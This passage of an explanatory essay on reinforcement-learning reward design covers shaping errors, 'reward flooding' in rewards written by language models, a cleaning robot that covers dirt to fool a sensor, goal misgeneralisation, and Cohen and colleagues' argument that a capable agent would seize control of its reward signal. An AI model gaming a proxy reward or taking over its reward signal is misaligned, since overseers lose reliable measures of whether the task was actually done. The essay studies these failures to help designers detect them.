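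Rewards learned from data have the same problem as the traffic proxy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still lead to a poor policy, mainly because training moves the policy to situations that are rare in that data.

### How people design rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. They judged that 13 included shaping rewards and that 2 more arguably did. Examples included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles and steering straight at all times. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic driver more room. Identifying shaping rewards takes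 some judgement because these publications seldom defined the task reward separately.

They also compared the returns of simple journeys where one is clearly better than the other. A car that never sets off does better than one that drives halfway and crashes, but seven of the nine rewards they could test this way gave the crash a higher return.

A reward can easily rank outcomes in the wrong order. Suppose a car earns 1 for each metre of a 400-metre trip and loses 100 for crashing. Crashing halfway earns 200 − 100 = 100, while staying parked earns 0. Raising the penalty to 1,000 corrects the order, since the crash now earns −800. But a completed trip earns 400, so setting out would still earn more on average than staying parked if the chance of a halfway crash were below one in three. To make the car refuse any trip with more than a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, the penalty would have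 to be about 400 million. Knox and colleagues recommend calculating this break-even risk and comparing it with the risk people accept.

Designers rarely work this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They adjust the reward, train, look at the result and adjust again. A reward found this way may work only with the algorithm and settings that the designer used.

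To test this, the researchers used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner's task is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers compared 5,196 rewards using different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms, and scored each by how many steps the trained learner spent not hungry.

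The rankings of the rewards were largely uncorrelated from one set-up to the next, so a reward that did well in one could do badly in another. The small pit shows one reason. When the robot earned a reward for every outward step, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 was enough to make rocking back and forth better than leaving.

They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for this task. Of these, 68 per cent produced a reward overfitted to their choice of algorithm and settings. For 53 per cent, the best policy under their reward wasn't the one they had intended. The grid was simple and the experts had only four numbers to set, so the task's complexity can't explain the errors.

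Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the experts' tendency to grade each situation by how good it was, whereas a learner adds the grades up. A designer who gives the pit robot 0.75 for being at the rim and 1 for getting out has graded both situations correctly, but the robot still earns 7.5 by staying at the rim forever.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as code, and they make some of the same mistakes. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for simulated tasks, most of them in small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. They found two common errors. Some rewards were based on mistakes about the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. In others, small rewards at every step outweighed the reward for finishing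 the task. They call this second problem *reward flooding*.

One reward for DoorKey, where the learner must fetch a key and unlock a door, gave 0.02 for every step forward. The learner walked in circles and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.99, the setting in these experiments, a reward given at every step forever is worth 100 times its size. If four steps in five go forward, walking in circles is worth about 1.6, more than a success reward of 1 that ends the run. Any steady reward above 0.01 a step would have this effect. A reward given only once, such as one for picking up the key, can't accumulate like this, though it may still change which route is best.

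To fix such errors, the researchers ran a short trial of 500 training runs with each new reward. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 per cent, the program warned the language model that the learner might be collecting rewards without finishing the task. The language model then revised its code, up to three times. The table gives success rates for four of the nine grid tasks, averaged over ten training runs.

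| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With repairs | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Better instructions may account for most of the large improvement that repairs seemed to produce on the first two tasks. Only the version with repairs included information for the language model about common failures. When Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same full instructions, single attempts improved a great deal. They tested three language models on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, and none of the six differences between a single attempt and a repaired one was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On DoorKey, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time at the first attempt,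 so repairs could add almost nothing.

On LavaGap and FourRooms, learners did best without any shaping. The automatic warning also caused problems on two tasks that involved running or hopping forward. These tasks had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 alongside rewards of around 2,000 and reported possible gaming every time. The language model responded by removing parts of the reward that worked.

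In DoorKey, researchers trained learners on every combination of five generated rewards and five random seeds, and estimated that the choice of reward accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in success. A designer working on that task would therefore learn more by generating several rewards and testing each than by repeating training with the same one.

### Shaping towards a faulty proxy

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) combines potential-based shaping with a proxy that has a known flaw. A robot moves on a 5 by 5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The task reward counts deliveries to the bin. The proxy is a cheap sensor that counts squares that don't look dirty, so covering a square raises it as much as cleaning one.

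The shaping potential was the negative distance to the nearest dirt or, once the robot was carrying some, the negative distance to the bin and on to the next dirt. It was meant to help the robot find useful squares without changing the best policy. But such shaping preserves the policy that is best under the sensor's reward. The shaping led the robot to the dirt, and the sensor then rewarded it for covering the dirt. After 500 training runs, the robot covered two squares and delivered nothing.

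Osei then subtracted 2 for each square the robot covered, and for any dirt it was still carrying when time ran out. These are the only two ways to make a square look clean without a delivery, so over any run

gain in squares that look clean = deliveries + penalised events

If a program stopped the robot after at most K such events, deliveries would be at least the sensor's gain minus K. The experiment used only the penalty, which discourages these events but doesn't limit their number.

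The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. By the same accounting, its sensor gain of 3 included one piece that it picked up and never delivered, so it hadn't entirely stopped gaming the sensor. The penalty may explain only part of the improvement, because the robot also had 800 training runs instead of 500, and half of each batch of training data came from recordings of honest cleaning. The published totals are also slightly inconsistent. Both robots reportedly finished with 23 clean-looking squares, but gains of 2 and 3 from the same starting layout can't produce the same total.

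The exact formula was possible because Osei built the flaw into the grid and knew both ways to exploit it. A designer who could list every way to exploit a real sensor would already know most of what they need to fix the reward.

### Comparing two rewards directly

Comparing the values of two candidate rewards step by step can be misleading, because potential-based shaping changes nearly every value without changing the best policy. Researchers have therefore developed measures that remove differences due to shaping before comparing rewards.

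Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) introduced a method for comparing reward functions, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. For each possible step, EPIC takes the reward, subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state, adds γ times the average reward for leaving the next state, and subtracts a constant. This cancels any potential-based part of the reward. EPIC then measures how well the adjusted rewards from the two functions correlate. The averages can include steps that the environment doesn't allow, such as a jump from the bottom of the pit straight to the outside, so the result may depend on rewards that the robot can never receive.

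*STARC*, by Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), describes a family of measures that take account of how the environment works. One version picks any fixed policy, calculates its return V from each state, and replaces the reward for each step with

R + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose the fixed policy in the pit is to stay put, with γ = 0.9, a task reward of 1 and Φ = x/4. The adjusted rewards are as follows.

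| Move | Task reward only | With potential-based shaping | With a position reward of x/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb within the pit | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Drop back | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step out | 1 | 1 | −5.5 |

The first two columns are identical, so the measure correctly treats the shaped reward as the same as the task reward. In the last column, stepping out has become the worst move, so the incentive to hover is visible before anyone trains a robot. To compare two rewards with a single number, one can treat their columns as vectors, scale each to length 1, and take the distance between them. This distance is 0 for identical rewards and 2 for opposite ones, and the position reward is about 1.83 from the task reward.

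Skalse, Farnik and colleagues proved that distances of this kind put upper and lower limits on how much a designer could lose by training on one reward while caring about the other. But the designer needs a task reward to compare against and some knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

These measures compare rewards, so they can't predict what a learner will do in situations its training didn't cover. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the program only for getting the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level.

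When the coin was moved elsewhere, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, the learner keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what the reward was for.

In another of their environments, the learner earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was always useful. When they tested the learner with plenty of keys and few chests, it went on collecting keys it had no use for.

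The reward was correct in both cases. In the original CoinRun levels, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end would be given at the same moments, so training didn't favor one goal over the other. Adding distance-based shaping wouldn't have helped, because the distance to the coin was also the distance to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues made the problem much less common by varying the training, placing the coin at random in a small share of the levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), studies the case where such levels are very rare. A learner trained on its average return can almost ignore them. Training instead on the levels where the learner falls furthest short of the best possible return gives the rare levels more weight. In the paper's grid worlds, this made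 goal misgeneralisation less likely but didn't always prevent it.

Turner (2022) argues more broadly in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that a reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and that it is a mistake to assume the trained system will want reward or aim at it. In the pit with a drop, for example, the distance penalty gives dropping a higher return than climbing out. But if the robot has always climbed out and never tried the drop, no update has ever made dropping more likely. The reward formula alone therefore doesn't determine what the robot learned.

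One reply is that training continues after the robot forms its first habits. If the robot explores enough to try the drop, the higher return will strengthen that behaviour until it replaces climbing. The more thoroughly a learner explores, the better the reward formula predicts its behaviour, whatever the learner represents internally. Some systems do aim at reward in a plain sense, since their planners search for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

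Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a stronger reply in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. A very capable learner would have two explanations for its past rewards: it was rewarded for changing the world in some way, or for whatever caused the reward signal to arrive. Its training data would fit both, just as the CoinRun levels fit both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They argue that, under certain assumptions, the learner would test the second explanation and eventually take control of the signal.

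The disagreement is mostly about which of these explanations training would favour in systems far more capable than those in these experiments. On either view, someone designing a reward for a simulated robot should work out which policies the reward favours and check which behaviours the robot has tried.

### Checks a designer can run

The easiest check needs no training. The designer writes down a few runs whose correct order is obvious, such as a clean escape, a slow escape, hovering at the rim and taking the drop, and calculates their returns with the real discount factor and the real rules for ending a run. Osei did something similar with two hand-written policies, one that covered dirt and another that delivered it. Over 20 random layouts, the policies averaged 24.0 and 23.9 on the sensor but 0 and 3.6 on deliveries. Osei could therefore see that the sensor didn't distinguish between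 the two policies before any robot had learned to exploit it.

This check catches only failures that the designer has thought of. Once training starts, the program should record task success separately from the reward. Knox and colleagues also recommend reporting the two returns separately. If the reward rises while success stays flat, that is a reason to watch some runs, but it doesn't prove gaming, because the learner may be partway to its first success. When Wang and colleagues switched off their gaming warning on KeyCorridor, average success rose from 71 to 100 per cent, although they had only three training runs in each condition. Trial length matters too. On the same task, trials of 300 runs led to a final success rate of 49 per cent, while trials of 800 runs led to a rate of 100 per cent.

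If a sensor or a learned model measures success, the designer also needs to look at some of the recorded successes. The NetHack program that hallucinated the Oracle instead of reaching it would have passed any check based on the recorded success rate.

If a reward works with one discount factor or algorithm, researchers should test it with another before using it to compare methods. Similarly, they can test for goal misgeneralisation by moving something that was always in the same place during training, such as the coin, and seeing where the learner goes.

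The last check is to vary when runs end. In the pit with a position reward of x/4 and a task reward of 1, climbing straight out earns 2.77. If runs stop after five steps, climbing to the rim and staying there earns only 2.35, so the reward appears to work. With a limit of six steps, staying earns 2.79, and with no limit it earns 6.78. A designer who tested only short runs would approve this reward, but a robot later given more time would earn more by staying at the rim than by leaving the pit.
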